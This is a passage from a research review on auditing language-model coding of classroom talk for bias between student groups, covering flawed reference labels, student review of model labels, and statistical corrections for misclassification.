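None of these identity experiments asked a model to apply a coding scheme to student talk, and such tests seem to be very rare. They would be easy to run. Suppose a model labels 1,000 student turns twice, with a different name attached each time. It labels 30 turns off-task only under the first name and 10 only under the second. If the names made no difference, these 40 changes would come from random variation between runs and should split about evenly. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would then be about 0.002. The first name has raised the off-task rate by two percentage points relative to the second.

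An ordinary audit that compared different students would need about 3,800 turns per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that small, assuming the model flags about a tenth of turns. The paired design needs far fewer because each turn serves as its own control. It also needs no reference labels, since the auditor only has to know that the two labels should match. Without reference labels, though, it can't show which of the two was right.

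Dialect is harder to swap than a name because a careless rewrite can change the meaning. *EduFair-Bench* doesn't include it. Ezema and colleagues explain that "She be tired after school" in African American English means that she is usually tired after school. If an auditor rewrote it as "She is tired after school", the classifier might be right to change the label because the meaning had changed. People who speak the dialect would have to write or check the pairs.

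One experiment could also combine the two kinds of comparison. Students from different groups could read the same scripted remarks aloud in the same room, as Scott's speakers did with their word list, and the auditor could run the recordings through the complete system, from recogniser to label. Any consistent difference between groups would come from their voices and how the software handled them. Speech read aloud is clearer than talk in a noisy group, so the experiment would probably underestimate the error rates in real classrooms.

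## Studies that question the reference labels

Unlike the paired tests of names and transcripts, most audits score a classifier against labels from human coders, so the coders' mistakes carry over into the audit.

Suppose two groups of students, A and B, each produce 1,000 utterances, and 100 in each group are truly off-task. The coders find all of these, but they also mark 60 of group B's on-task utterances as off-task, perhaps because students in that group joke while they work. One model copies the coders exactly, and another gives every utterance its true label.

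| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly off-task | 100 | 100 |
| Off-task according to the coders | 100 | 160 |
| Copying model, errors found by the audit | 0 | 0 |
| Copying model, real false-positive rate | 0% | 6.7% |
| Correct model, true-positive rate found by the audit | 100% | 62.5% |

The model that copies the coders' labels passes the audit, although it wrongly flags 60 of group B's 900 on-task utterances as off-task and none of group A's. The correct model fails because it seems to miss 60 of the 160 group B utterances that the coders labelled off-task. Retraining it to close that gap would make it repeat the coders' mistake.

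A second coder reveals the first coder's error only if she doesn't also label joking as off-task. If she labels correctly, kappa between the two coders is 1 in group A and 0.74 in group B. The lower value is a warning, but it doesn't show which coder is right. If she makes the same error, kappa is 1 in both groups. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (Thomas, Borchers and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example of coders who define engagement as raising a hand. They will agree almost perfectly, and a model trained on their labels will miss every student who is engaged but quiet.

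Thomas and colleagues distinguish noise, which is random variation between judgements, from bias, which pushes judgements in one direction. Repeated ratings of the same material are enough to measure noise, but not to detect a bias that every coder shares.

### Models that agree with experts better than other experts do

*All that Glitters* (Hardy, 2025) examines ratings of teaching rather than labels of student talk, but the same difficulty arises. The 63 raters were unusually well prepared. All had been recruited for their mathematical background, passed a certification exam and attended regular meetings to keep their standards aligned. They watched videos from about 300 fourth- and fifth-grade mathematics classrooms and scored segments of each lesson on 13 aspects of instruction. Even so, the rank correlation between two raters of the same lesson was only 0.19 to 0.47, depending on the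 aspect.

Hardy trained several encoders, small language models similar to BERT, to predict the scores from lesson transcripts. He compared their scores with those that other researchers had obtained from ChatGPT using three prompts and no training on rated lessons. The table covers the four aspects that ChatGPT had scored. "Agreement" is the rank correlation with a human rater. "Stability" is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between teachers.

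| | Agreement: humans | Encoders | ChatGPT | Stability: humans | Encoders | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's explanations | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Imprecise mathematical language | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Response to student errors | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Student questions and reasoning | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.00 |

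The encoders agreed with a human rater better than a second human did on all 13 aspects. An earlier version of the study, Hardy's *All that Glitters* (2024), shows that this number depends on the measure. The encoders did better on all 13 by weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, but on only nine by Cohen's kappa and seven by exact agreement.

A model trained on many raters can correlate better with a rater than a second rater does, without understanding the lesson any better, because training averages out the raters' individual noise. Suppose each rating consists of a part that all raters share and some noise of the rater's own. If two raters correlate at r, a model that reproduced only the shared part would correlate with either of them at √r. For explanations, r was 0.27, so √r is 0.52, and the encoders reached 0.46. The shared part also contains any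 prejudice that the raters have in common, so the model learns that too.

The stability figures come from generalizability theory, a branch of testing research that divides the variation in scores among its sources. Hardy estimated how much came from differences between teachers, between lessons by the same teacher, between segments of a lesson, and between raters. Lasting differences between teachers accounted for only 9% to 15% of the variation in the human scores for these aspects. Some of the remaining variation may reflect real differences in teaching quality, since a teacher can explain fractions well and decimals badly.

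For explanations, the encoders had good agreement but no stability. Hardy suspects that they had picked up speech patterns that tend to accompany high scores but have little to do with explaining. The transcripts didn't identify the speaker, so the encoders could hardly have told a teacher's explanation from a student's. Judged by agreement alone, they would have seemed ready to replace the experts.

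### Separating a rater's bias from the rating

Hardy also used a hierarchical rater model, which treats the correct score as unknown and estimates it together with each rater's habits. If ξ is the correct score for a segment, the probability that a rater gives it the score k is proportional to

exp{ −[k − (ξ + φ)]² / (2ψ²) }

Here φ is the rater's bias and ψ is the rater's inconsistency. If a segment deserves a 2 on a three-point scale, a rater with φ = −0.5 and ψ = 0.5 will give it a 1 as often as a 2, and almost never a 3. The same procedure works for models because each model can be treated as another rater.

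To test fairness, Hardy estimated φ separately for Black and white teachers, since a fair rater has the same φ for both. He reports an average difference of −0.62 on a standardised scale, apparently for the ChatGPT scores, meaning that these scores were harsher on Black teachers. He suspects that the model reacted to features of African American English, though he didn't test this directly. The encoders were at least as fair as the human raters on the four aspects in the table. On another aspect, where the human raters barely agreed, every encoder was biased against Black teachers. Fewer than 1% of the training labels for that aspect had the highest score, so the encoders may have learned from a few unusual lessons.

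Hardy advises against using any of these models in schools, even if a person checks the scores. The ChatGPT scores are several years old, and current models may do much better.

The rater model can find one harsh rater among many fair ones because the other ratings indicate the segment's correct score. If all 63 raters were equally harsh on Black teachers, the model would estimate lower correct scores for those teachers, and every rater would look fair. Hardy acknowledges that the models would inherit such a bias. In the opening example, the method would miss the 60 wrong labels if all the coders made the same mistake. An auditor therefore needs evidence from someone other than the coders, most obviously the student.

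### Boredom according to observers and according to students

For *Says Who*, researchers collected both kinds of label from 124 middle-school students who played Crystal Island, a science mystery game, over two days of ordinary lessons. Two certified observers recorded 1,716 judgements of the students' emotions. A character in the game also texted the students to ask how they felt, which produced 547 answers.

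The observers recorded engaged concentration more than 80% of the time and boredom about 5%. The students said they were focused in 28.9% of their answers and bored in 31.7%. Timing may explain some of this gap, because observers visited students in a fixed order while the game mostly prompted students when they reached a milestone. But the researchers note that earlier studies have also found much more boredom in self-reports than in observations.

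They then trained one set of detectors on the observers' labels and another on the students' answers. Each set performed about equally well against its own labels, with AUCs of roughly 0.67 to 0.80. But when they ran both sets on the same 15,964 clips of play, the results had little in common.

| Emotion | Correlation between the two detectors |
|---|---|
| Delight or happiness | 0.24 |
| Engaged concentration or focus | 0.20 |
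| Frustration | 0.16 |
| Boredom | 0.09 |
| Confusion | 0.01 |

When the detector trained on students' answers indicated boredom, the one trained on observations was more likely to indicate confusion (0.17) than boredom. Two inaccurate detectors of the same emotion would also correlate weakly, so the disagreement can't be attributed entirely to the labels.

Comparison with other information about the students didn't settle which labels were better. Students whom the observer-based detector more often classified as bored tended to learn less from the game (a correlation of −0.39). Boredom according to the detector based on students' answers was associated with lower confidence in science (−0.29). Both detectors' measures of boredom were associated with lower interest in the activity. The researchers suggest that observers catch momentary reactions, while students' answers also reflect lasting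 attitudes, and they recommend using both.

The study didn't compare groups of students, but it matters for audits that do. Observers may miss an emotion more often in one group than in another, and a group that is reluctant to admit confusion will under-report it. A gap between groups that appears with both observer labels and self-reports is much harder to dismiss as a labelling problem.

### Standards other than agreement

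In *Beyond Agreement*, Thomas, Borchers and Koedinger (2025) argue that education researchers rely too heavily on agreement between coders as proof that their labels are good. Coders can agree because they read a remark superficially, or disagree because it has two reasonable interpretations. The paper describes five ways to supplement agreement measures, but these differ greatly in how well they would detect a bias against one group.

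Comparative judgement asks raters which of two answers is better instead of asking for a score. In one study of reading comprehension, this raised Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure similar to kappa, from 0.66 to 0.80. The method reduces noise but does not remove bias that raters share. If every rater hears standard English as more thoughtful, their choices will agree but still be biased.

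Using experts to settle difficult cases has a similar limit. In one project, experts reviewed labels that language models had disputed, and their kappa rose from 0.486 to 0.851 after they discussed their differences. Higher agreement is to be expected after such a discussion. In the later paper, Thomas and colleagues themselves warn that discussing labels until kappa reaches a target can erase legitimate disagreement, especially if nobody records how each case was resolved.

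Multi-label annotation keeps the disagreement by storing several labels for the same text. Researchers studying offensive messages recorded whether each one contained offensive words, whether it was offensive under a more lenient reading, and how a member of the group it mentioned might take it. Coders of classroom talk could likewise record whether a remark was about the task and, separately, whether the student meant it as part of the work.

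Tests of predictive validity compare labels with a measure from outside the coding process. In one study, trainee tutors wrote what they would say to a student who had made a mistake and answered multiple-choice questions on the same skill. Their multiple-choice results correlated at 0.42 with human scores of the written answers, 0.41 with GPT-4o's scores and 0.48 with those of LearnLM, Google's model for education. With 88 participants, those differences are well within chance, but the result suggests that the models' scores were about as informative as the human ones.

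This kind of test could reveal the coders' bias in the opening example. If off-task talk really reduces learning, the 60 wrong labels should weaken the link between off-task labels and test results in group B. An auditor would have to compute the link separately for each group. The outside measure must also be free of the coders' bias. If teachers are irritated by the same jokes and give lower grades for them, the wrong labels will predict the grades and appear valid. Thomas and colleagues (2026) add that a label can predict an outcome even if it measures the wrong thing. A detector that mistakes frustration for confusion may still predict poor results, because the two often occur together.

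The last approach, which they call close-the-loop validity, tests whether a system built on the labels improves learning. Their example is Tutor CoPilot, which suggests teaching strategies to tutors during a session. In an experiment, tutors who had access to it used more of the recommended strategies, and their students mastered more of the material. Thomas, Borchers and Koedinger point out that the researchers didn't link particular strategies to particular gains. An average gain could also hide labels that work badly for one group.

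### Four students review their own labels

None of these approaches involves asking the students whose talk was labelled. Liliana Santos-Deonizio and three colleagues at Stanford did ask students, for *When Youth Enter The Chat*. In the first year of their project, they recorded middle-school students working together on mathematics in two large urban districts on the West Coast of the United States. Every group included at least one student who spoke Spanish at home. Six current or former educators (four white, one Latina and one Asian) then labelled 41,196 sentences from five transcripts.

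For each code, GPT-5.1 received a definition, three examples and three counterexamples, and decided whether the code applied to each sentence. The table shows how well its decisions matched the educators' labels for the seven codes that the students later reviewed. The researchers calculated the first F1 before they revised the definitions and corrected inconsistent human labels, and the other figures afterwards.

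| Code | F1 before | F1 after | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 0.717 | 0.947 | 0.955 | 0.938 |
| Off-task | 0.764 | 0.817 | 0.734 | 0.921 |
| Claim | 0.653 | 0.757 | 0.894 | 0.656 |
| Understanding | 0.639 | 0.700 | 0.605 | 0.830 |
| Talk about the recording | 0.661 | 0.682 | 0.564 | 0.863 |
| Next step | 0.586 | 0.631 | 0.515 | 0.815 |
| Disagreement | 0.429 | 0.473 | 0.481 | 0.464 |

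The largest improvement was for questions and came mainly from correcting the human labels. Many of the model's apparent mistakes on this code were errors by the educators. The final scores are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers used the same transcripts to find the problems and measure the improvement. If people recheck labels mainly where a model disagrees with them, agreement is very unlikely to fall.

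In the second year, Santos-Deonizio spent months in one eighth-grade classroom and got to know four students, whom the paper calls Ximena, Destiny, Diego and Drake. Two are Latino, one is Latina and Haitian, and one is African American. Each student reviewed a recent conversation from their mathematics lesson and explained what they had been thinking. They then saw GPT-5.1's labels and said which ones they disagreed with.

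| Labels rejected | Ximena | Destiny | Diego | Drake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-task | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 5 |
| Claim | 3 of 17 | 1 of 4 | 5 of 12 | 0 of 6 |
| The other five codes | 1 of 9 | 2 of 20 | 1 of 18 | 2 of 12 |

The students rejected 21 of the model's 121 labels (17%), and 15 of those 21 were "off-task" or "claim" labels. Ximena and Destiny, friends who often worked together, had the same number of "off-task" labels, but Ximena rejected most of hers and Destiny rejected none.

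### Errors of the model and faults of the scheme

A student may object to a label because the model misapplied a definition or because the definition itself is poor, and these problems need different remedies. The educators don't seem to have labelled these conversations, so the written definitions are the only way to tell which problem occurred. The scheme defines off-task talk as talk unrelated to the assigned task or how to engage with it, and a claim as a mathematical statement or conjecture that could be proved false.

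| Remark and label | Student's objection | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| "Ten, twenty, thirty, forty" (claim) | Ximena was counting to work something out | Model, since counting asserts nothing |
| "you're asking the wrong person" (off-task) | Ximena was answering a question about the work | Model, since the scheme has a code for talk about one's own understanding |
| "Math pisses me off" (off-task) | Ximena was talking about mathematics, "but not in a good way" | Scheme, since the definition doesn't cover frustration with the task |
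| "I feel like it's twenty-eight for some reason" (claim) | Diego was guessing | Scheme, since it counts a conjecture as a claim |

Diego's remark also received the label "disagreement", although he said he hadn't ruled out any other answer. When Santos-Deonizio asked what he would call it instead, he replied, "There's no guess?" The scheme had no code for guessing or brainstorming, so a model that followed it more faithfully would still have labelled his guess a claim.

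A third kind of fault lies in the transcript, so changing the model or the list of codes would not correct it. "Yeah" can be agreement or a filler, and often only the tone of voice shows which. One boy in the class rarely spoke but worked steadily on his own, so a count of academic talk would rank him far below the talkative Drake.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, tried to measure how much of a model's error comes from the task itself. (This is not the Xu who measured fairness with pseudo-R².) They gave four education tasks, such as rating how far a teacher builds on a student's remark, to two new coders who had not helped to create the reference labels. If the new coders are wrong on a share h of the items and the model on a share m, the part of the model's error that Xu and colleagues attribute to the task is

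m × h / (h + m)

They attribute the remaining error to the model. GPT-5 made fewer errors than GPT-3.5 on every task, but the part of the error attributed to the task changed by less than one percentage point. They conclude that better models reduce the model's own errors but not those caused by the task's ambiguity.

Much of this stability comes from the formula itself. With h = 0.20, the task part falls only from 13.3% to 12.0% when a model's error rate drops from 40% to 30%, whatever the reason for the improvement. The formula also compares only how often people and models are wrong, and they could be wrong about different items. Using a fresh pair of coders is still useful. If the new coders and the model disagree with the reference labels on the same utterances, an auditor should suspect the labels or the definitions. In the opening example, that would happen on 60 utterances in group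 B and none in group A, provided the new coders didn't share the first coders' habit.

### How much weight the students' objections can bear

*When Youth Enter The Chat* covers only four students in one classroom, a limitation Santos-Deonizio and colleagues acknowledge. It can show that a certain kind of mistake occurs but not how common it is. The study also had no comparison group. White students might have rejected just as many labels, in which case the scheme would be poor but not biased against any particular group.

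Students also care how others describe them, so a student who sees the label "off-task" beside her own words has a reason to argue. This doesn't explain why Diego rejected five claim labels that made him look mathematically active, though Ximena did ask for the more flattering label "reasoning" instead of "claim" when she was counting. An interview that invites disagreement may produce some, while other students may be too polite to contradict an adult's software.

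A student's authority on her own talk has limits, too. She knows best what she meant, but a teacher may want to know whether the remark helped the group, and other people can judge that as well. One of the remarks that Ximena defended as on-task was that she was smart enough to be in high school, because she reasoned that she had been talking about mathematics. A teacher could accept her account of what she meant and still say that the remark did not help the group with the problem they were working on.

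The most serious objection to letting students define the labels is that groups become hard to compare. If every student decided what counts as off-task, a rate of 30% in one group and 20% in another might only mean that the groups use the word differently. *Says Who* makes this point about emotions, since students may have different names for the same experience while trained observers try to use the same ones. An audit needs one definition for everyone, but that definition doesn't have to come from adults alone. A common standard can be applied consistently and still be unfair, as may have happened with the coders in the opening example.

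### Combining student review with a common standard

Students can help most before the coding starts. Santos-Deonizio and colleagues involved them only after the scheme and prompts existed, and expect that earlier involvement would reveal more problems. Students from each group could review sample conversations, propose missing codes such as "guess", and point out where a definition doesn't fit what they mean. The researchers would then write down the final definitions, including a rule for complaints about the task, and apply them to every group.

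Coders from several backgrounds would next label a random sample from each group without seeing the model's output. Thomas and colleagues (2026) report that people become less accurate when they see a wrong suggestion from a model, so reference labels that began as a model's suggestions may reproduce its errors. Thomas and colleagues also want researchers to publish who the coders were and what they disagreed about. In an audit, the most useful figure would be the rate of disagreement for each group.

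Students would then review the labels on a random sample of their own remarks, including remarks that received no label, to catch reasoning the model missed. For each objection, a coder who doesn't know the student's group would decide whether the model misapplied the definition, the definition was at fault, or the transcript left out something important. The coder could reject an objection, so students couldn't remove a label just because they disliked it. If one group's objections pointed to faults in the definitions far more often than another's, the scheme would need changing even if the model followed it perfectly.

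This would need more than four students. Detecting a difference between rejection rates of 15% and 25% takes about 250 independent labels per group. Labels from one student are far from independent, as Ximena and Destiny show. If each student reviewed 20 labels and the intraclass correlation were 0.2, each group would need about 60 students.

The auditor could then score the classifier twice, once against the coders' original labels and once against the labels corrected after the review. In the opening example, the copying model would pass the first test. If the students had explained their jokes and the coders had accepted the explanation, the model would fail the second test, with 60 false positives in group B.

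## Analyses of what labelling errors do to conclusions about student groups

An auditor who knows a classifier's error rates in each group can calculate how much the errors distort a comparison between the groups. The auditor can also use those rates to correct the distorted figures, but only if the rates are accurate.

### How equal groups come to look different

Suppose that two groups of students both reason aloud in 30% of their turns. In both groups, a classifier wrongly labels 5% of the other turns as reasoning. It finds 80% of the real reasoning in group A but only 65% in group B, perhaps because group B's way of putting an argument was rare in the training data. Every turn labelled as reasoning is either real reasoning that the classifier found or other talk that it mistook for reasoning. With π as the true rate,

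observed rate = TPR·π + FPR·(1−π)

For group A this gives 0.80 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.70 = 27.5%, and for group B 0.65 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.70 = 23%. A researcher who saw these rates on a dashboard might look for the cause of a difference that doesn't exist.

When labelling errors create a false gap between student groups, more data makes that gap more likely to be statistically significant. With 500 turns per group, the 95% margin of error on the gap is about 5.4 percentage points, so a gap of 4.5 points wouldn't be significant. With 10,000 turns per group, the margin shrinks to 1.2 points, and the same gap would be significant.

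The same errors can hide a real difference. If group B reasoned in 37.5% of its turns, the classifier would label 27.5% of turns as reasoning in both groups. Similarly, the Black tutors' lead in talk moves nearly vanished with machine transcripts.

### Recovering the true rates

Solving the equation for π gives

π = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For group A this is (0.275 − 0.05) / 0.75 = 0.30, and for group B (0.23 − 0.05) / 0.60 = 0.30, so the gap disappears. Epidemiologists call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, a tutorial, notes that it fails when the true-positive and false-positive rates are equal, because a positive result then gives no information. It is also unstable when the two rates are close. If they are 0.30 and 0.20, an error of one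 percentage point in the observed rate changes the estimate by ten. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes the same instability when researchers use language models to grade other models' answers.

The correction needs separate error rates for each group. If an auditor used the average true-positive rate, 0.725, for both groups, the corrected rates would be 33.3% and 26.7%, and the false gap would grow from 4.5 points to 6.7.

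Correcting for labelling errors also requires error rates that apply to the turns under study. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), a content moderation paper, shows that error rates from a convenient test set give a wrong correction if some kinds of item are harder to label than others. An auditor who measured error rates on orderly whole-class discussions would therefore get the correction wrong for noisy group work.

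The interval for a corrected rate also has to reflect uncertainty in the estimated error rates. According to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, several common intervals treat the error rates as known exactly, while the one Rogan and Gladen proposed allows for the uncertainty but performs poorly. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) applied the correction separately to each condition in a test of language models and found that 48 checked items per condition were too few for a precise result.

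Conclusions also depend on whose labels count as correct. *AraCrypto-ML* (2026) used a language model to classify Arabic Facebook posts about cryptocurrency, and it labelled 23.3% of them educational. The corrected figure was 19.5% using the agreed human labels, 12.7% using the first annotator's labels and 24.0% using the second's.

### Interviews in which errors depended on the speaker

*Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao, 2023) was an early test of whether labelling errors differ between speakers enough to change a study's findings. It used transcripts of 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi neighbours about their hopes for their eldest child. Sociologists had coded 789 of the interviews by hand. ChatGPT and two versions of Meta's Llama 2 were given a definition of each code and four worked examples,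 then coded the answers. The comparison between human and model coding covered 19 codes, such as religious aspirations and low educational ambition.

Ashwin and colleagues tested whether speakers' characteristics, including refugee status, sex, education and income, predicted the difference between each model's label and the sociologists' label. The characteristics predicted the difference for many of the codes. For small classifiers trained on the sociologists' labels, they predicted it for only one code, which is about what chance would produce in 19 tests.

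ChatGPT's labelling errors changed the findings. The sociologists' labels showed that low educational ambition was significantly more common among refugees than among their neighbours. With ChatGPT's labels, the difference was reversed and not significant. ChatGPT's labels also suggested that parents were more likely to have low ambitions for an eldest son, which the sociologists' labels didn't support.

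This test can detect a problem even when a model's error rates are equal across groups. The classifier described earlier found 80% of off-task talk and wrongly flagged 10% of other talk in two groups with base rates of 20% and 10%. It flagged 24% of talk in the first group and 17% in the second, overestimating off-task talk by 4 and 7 points, so group membership would predict its errors. This distorts the comparison between the groups, but it doesn't show that the model treats similar remarks differently depending on who makes them.

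The study used 2023 models on machine translations of the interviews. Current models would probably code these answers much better. Ashwin and colleagues suspected that the bias would persist as models improved, but had no later models to test.

### Testing 2,361 hypotheses twice

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) studied the problem on a much larger scale in *Large Language Model Hacking*. They collected 37 labelling tasks from published social science, such as judging whether a sentence in a party manifesto leans left or right, and had 18 language models produce 13 million labels with several prompts per task. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each about a difference between two groups of texts, such as those by male and female authors. They ran the regression for each hypothesis twice, once with human labels and once with a model's.

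GPT-4o did best, but its labels showed a significant difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it 32% of the time and reversed its direction 4% of the time. Baumann and colleagues average these two error rates, which gives a risk of 31% for GPT-4o and about 50% for the smallest models. The wording of the prompt explained very little of the variation in risk, and the risk was no lower on tasks where people agreed closely.

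A researcher could usually get the result they wanted by choosing the model and prompt. For 94% of the hypotheses where no real difference existed, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. With only the seven best models, the figure was still 70%.

Human labels offered the best protection against false positives. Analyses that used only model labels, or mixed model and human labels without correction, had false-positive rates of 30–38%, compared with around 10% for analyses that used only 100 human labels. Baumann and colleagues say that 100 human labels beat 100,000 model labels, although the second number seems to be illustrative, since no dataset in the analysis had more than 10,000 texts.

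That comparison makes small samples look better than they are. Labels assigned at random had a false-positive rate of 8%, lower than any model's, because they hardly ever show a difference, but they missed 93% of the real differences. A sample of 100 human labels also misses real differences, though less often. If one group reasons aloud in 30% of turns and another in 20%, a test with 50 turns from each will detect the difference only about one time in five. So 100 labels are too few to reassure a school that no gap exists.

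Baumann and colleagues treated a difference as real if it was significant with human labels. This raises the error rate, because a p-value of 0.04 with one set of labels and 0.06 with the other counts as a wrong conclusion. Results close to the 0.05 threshold were the least reliable. They also dropped texts on which the annotators disagreed, which lowers the error rate because their tasks were clearer than much classroom talk.

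Newer models are more accurate than GPT-4o, and the risk in the study fell as models became more capable. But accuracy alone doesn't remove the problem when the dataset is very large. If a model finds 95% of one group's reasoning and 92% of another's, and the true rate is 30% in both, the measured rates would differ by 0.9 percentage points. With 100,000 turns per group, the margin of error is 0.4 points, so this false gap would be statistically significant.

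### Models that score alike but disagree

Models with similar test scores can get different questions right, so choosing the one with the best score may not be a sufficient precaution. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, compared models' answers on MMLU-Pro, a large multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. Models with similar overall scores gave different answers to between 16% and 66% of the questions, and for the best models the range was 16–38%.

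Yang and Wang simulated a medical study in which the true effect of a drug on a side effect was 1.0 on the regression's scale. Three simulated annotators read the patients' notes.

| Annotator | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Makes mistakes at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of cases among treated patients, 1% among others | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of cases among treated patients, 30% among others | 93.8% | 1.43 |

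The least accurate annotator came closer to the truth than either of the two accurate ones, which erred in opposite directions. If "treated" and "others" were English learners and native speakers, the classifiers in the last two rows would have nearly identical accuracy but produce contradictory findings about the students.

Yang and Wang then reanalysed a real trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 first- and second-graders in 30 American schools. Based on human raters' scores, the programme's effect on argumentative writing about social studies topics was 0.44. Eight language models scored the same essays with the same rubric. The effects estimated from their scores ranged from 0.19 to 0.35, all positive and significant but smaller than the original. The effect was fairly modest for the model whose scores correlated best with the human ones (0.73), and largest for a model with a correlation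 of 0.65.

Yang and Wang recommend repeating the main analysis with several strong models. That would have shown the spread in this trial, but not that all eight models fell short of the human raters. Rerunning the analysis checks the choice of model but can't replace a sample of human scores. When they reanalysed another study, on Russian television news, two of the eight models reversed the main finding.

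### One coaching trial, six sets of scores

The closest evidence here comes from a trial of classroom talk. *Multi-Dimensional Performance Analysis of Large Language Models for Classroom Discussion Assessment* (Tran, Pierce and colleagues, *Journal of Educational Data Mining*, 2024) used 112 transcripts of fourth- and fifth-grade English lessons in a Texas district. Eight teachers had received online coaching in leading discussions and 23 had not. Human raters had scored each lesson from 1 to 4 on several dimensions, such as whether students supported their claims with evidence or reasons. Three of the dimensions made up a score for overall quality.

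Tran and colleagues rescored the lessons with a BERT model trained on hand-coded lessons from the same study, and with two small open language models, Mistral and Vicuna. They used each language model in two ways, to judge the talk one turn at a time and to extract examples from longer passages. The table shows how much faster scores rose in the coached teachers' lessons than in the others. An asterisk marks a significant effect.

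| Source of scores | Overall quality | Students' evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 1.29* | 2.30* |
| BERT | 1.21* | 1.77* |
| Mistral, turn by turn | 0.85* | 2.04* |
| Mistral, extracted examples | 0.61 | 1.55 |
| Vicuna, turn by turn | 0.13 | 1.64* |
| Vicuna, extracted examples | 0.71 | 2.03* |

Only one of the four language-model methods led to the same conclusions as the human scores, although Tran and colleagues had picked all four because they agreed with the human raters better than BERT did. A district that chose its scoring method for its agreement with human raters would have rejected BERT, and could easily have concluded that the coaching didn't improve discussions overall.

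The differences come from the scoring alone, because all six rows describe the same lessons. But with only eight coached teachers, a few unusual scores can change an effect substantially, and the standard errors for overall quality were between 0.32 and 0.44. The automatic scores also varied less than the human ones, which makes their effects look smaller. In standard deviations of each set of scores, the effect on overall quality was 1.47 for the human raters, 1.42 for Mistral working turn by turn, 1.95 for BERT and only 0.25 for Vicuna working turn by turn. Mistral and Vicuna are very small language models by current standards, so the result is better evidence against relying on agreement than against using language models.

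### Design-based supervised learning

A researcher studying classroom talk who needs some human labels anyway can use them to correct the model's labels as well as check them. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) present a method for this, design-based supervised learning, in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*.

1. The model labels every turn.
2. The researcher draws a random sample of turns, records the probability p with which each turn could enter the sample, and has people label it.
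3. From the hand-labelled turns, the researcher builds a formula that predicts the human label from the model's label and anything else known about the turn. The prediction for a turn always comes from a formula fitted to other turns.
4. Each turn receives a corrected value, and the researcher uses these values to compare the groups.

With g as the prediction, Y as the human label, and R equal to 1 for turns in the sample and 0 for the rest,

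corrected value = g + (R/p)·(Y − g)

A turn that nobody checked keeps its predicted value. If a school has 10,000 turns from each group and people label 400 from each, the probability p that a turn is checked is 0.04. A turn with a prediction of 0 that a person labels as reasoning gets a value of 0 + (1 − 0)/0.04 = 25. A value of 25 is meaningless for a single turn, but the turn also represents 24 that nobody checked, so the average over all turns comes out right.

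The effect is easiest to see if the prediction is the model's own label. In the example at the start of this section, people would find about 120 turns of reasoning among the 400 from group B, and the model would label 92. The model's count is 28 turns too low, or 7 percentage points, so correcting its rate of 23% gives 30%. In group A the model would label 110 turns, or 27.5%, which is 2.5 points too low, so the corrected rate is also 30%. This correction doesn't require estimating a true-positive or false-positive rate.

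The true gap between these groups is zero, and the table compares four ways of estimating it. The comparison assumes that the sample matches the population exactly and that turns are independent. Real turns cluster by student, so the actual margins would be wider.

| Method | Estimated gap | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Model's labels, no correction | 4.5 points | ±1.2 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 0 | ±6.6 |
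| 400 hand-labelled turns per group, no model | 0 | ±6.4 |
| Design-based supervised learning | 0 | ±4.8 |

The uncorrected labels give the narrowest interval, but it does not contain the true value. The Rogan–Gladen correction is no more precise here than using the hand labels alone, so it is mainly useful when an earlier audit has already produced trustworthy error rates. The design-based method is about as precise as hand-labelling 700 turns per group without a model. It therefore saves a useful amount of hand-labelling, though far less than the 10,000 machine labels might suggest.

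How much the correction improves on hand labels alone depends on how accurate the model is. Egami and colleagues used 100 hand labels to estimate how common each category was in a range of datasets. In a dataset of misinformation, where the model was right 78% of the time, the corrected estimates had a typical error of 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the hand labels alone and 9.2 for the model alone. In a dataset where the model was right only 40% of the time, the correction did no better than the hand labels alone.

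Baumann and colleagues' results are less favourable. The method reduced false positives but missed many more real differences than analysis with uncorrected labels did. With 1,000 human labels, using those labels alone gave the best balance of errors on average. Some of the missed differences are unavoidable, because intervals that account for labelling error are wider, which makes differences harder to detect. The method's advantage over hand labels alone should be larger with today's more accurate models, but that needs testing on classroom talk.

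A researcher can reduce the cost by choosing the sample well. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, advise drawing the hand-labelled sample separately from each subgroup that the study will compare. The researcher can also oversample turns from a small group, or turns that the model has given a rare label, as long as every turn has some chance of selection and the researcher records that probability.

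### Errors in the hand-labelled sample

The method's guarantee assumes that the human labels in the sample are correct, but errors in human labels are common. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, simulated datasets of 50,000 items in which two coders labelled a random tenth and sometimes made mistakes. When the true relationship between a characteristic and the label was 1.0, the corrected estimates were too low by 0.41 to 0.85, and none of the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value. Combining the coders' labels didn't help, because both tended to mislabel the same difficult items.

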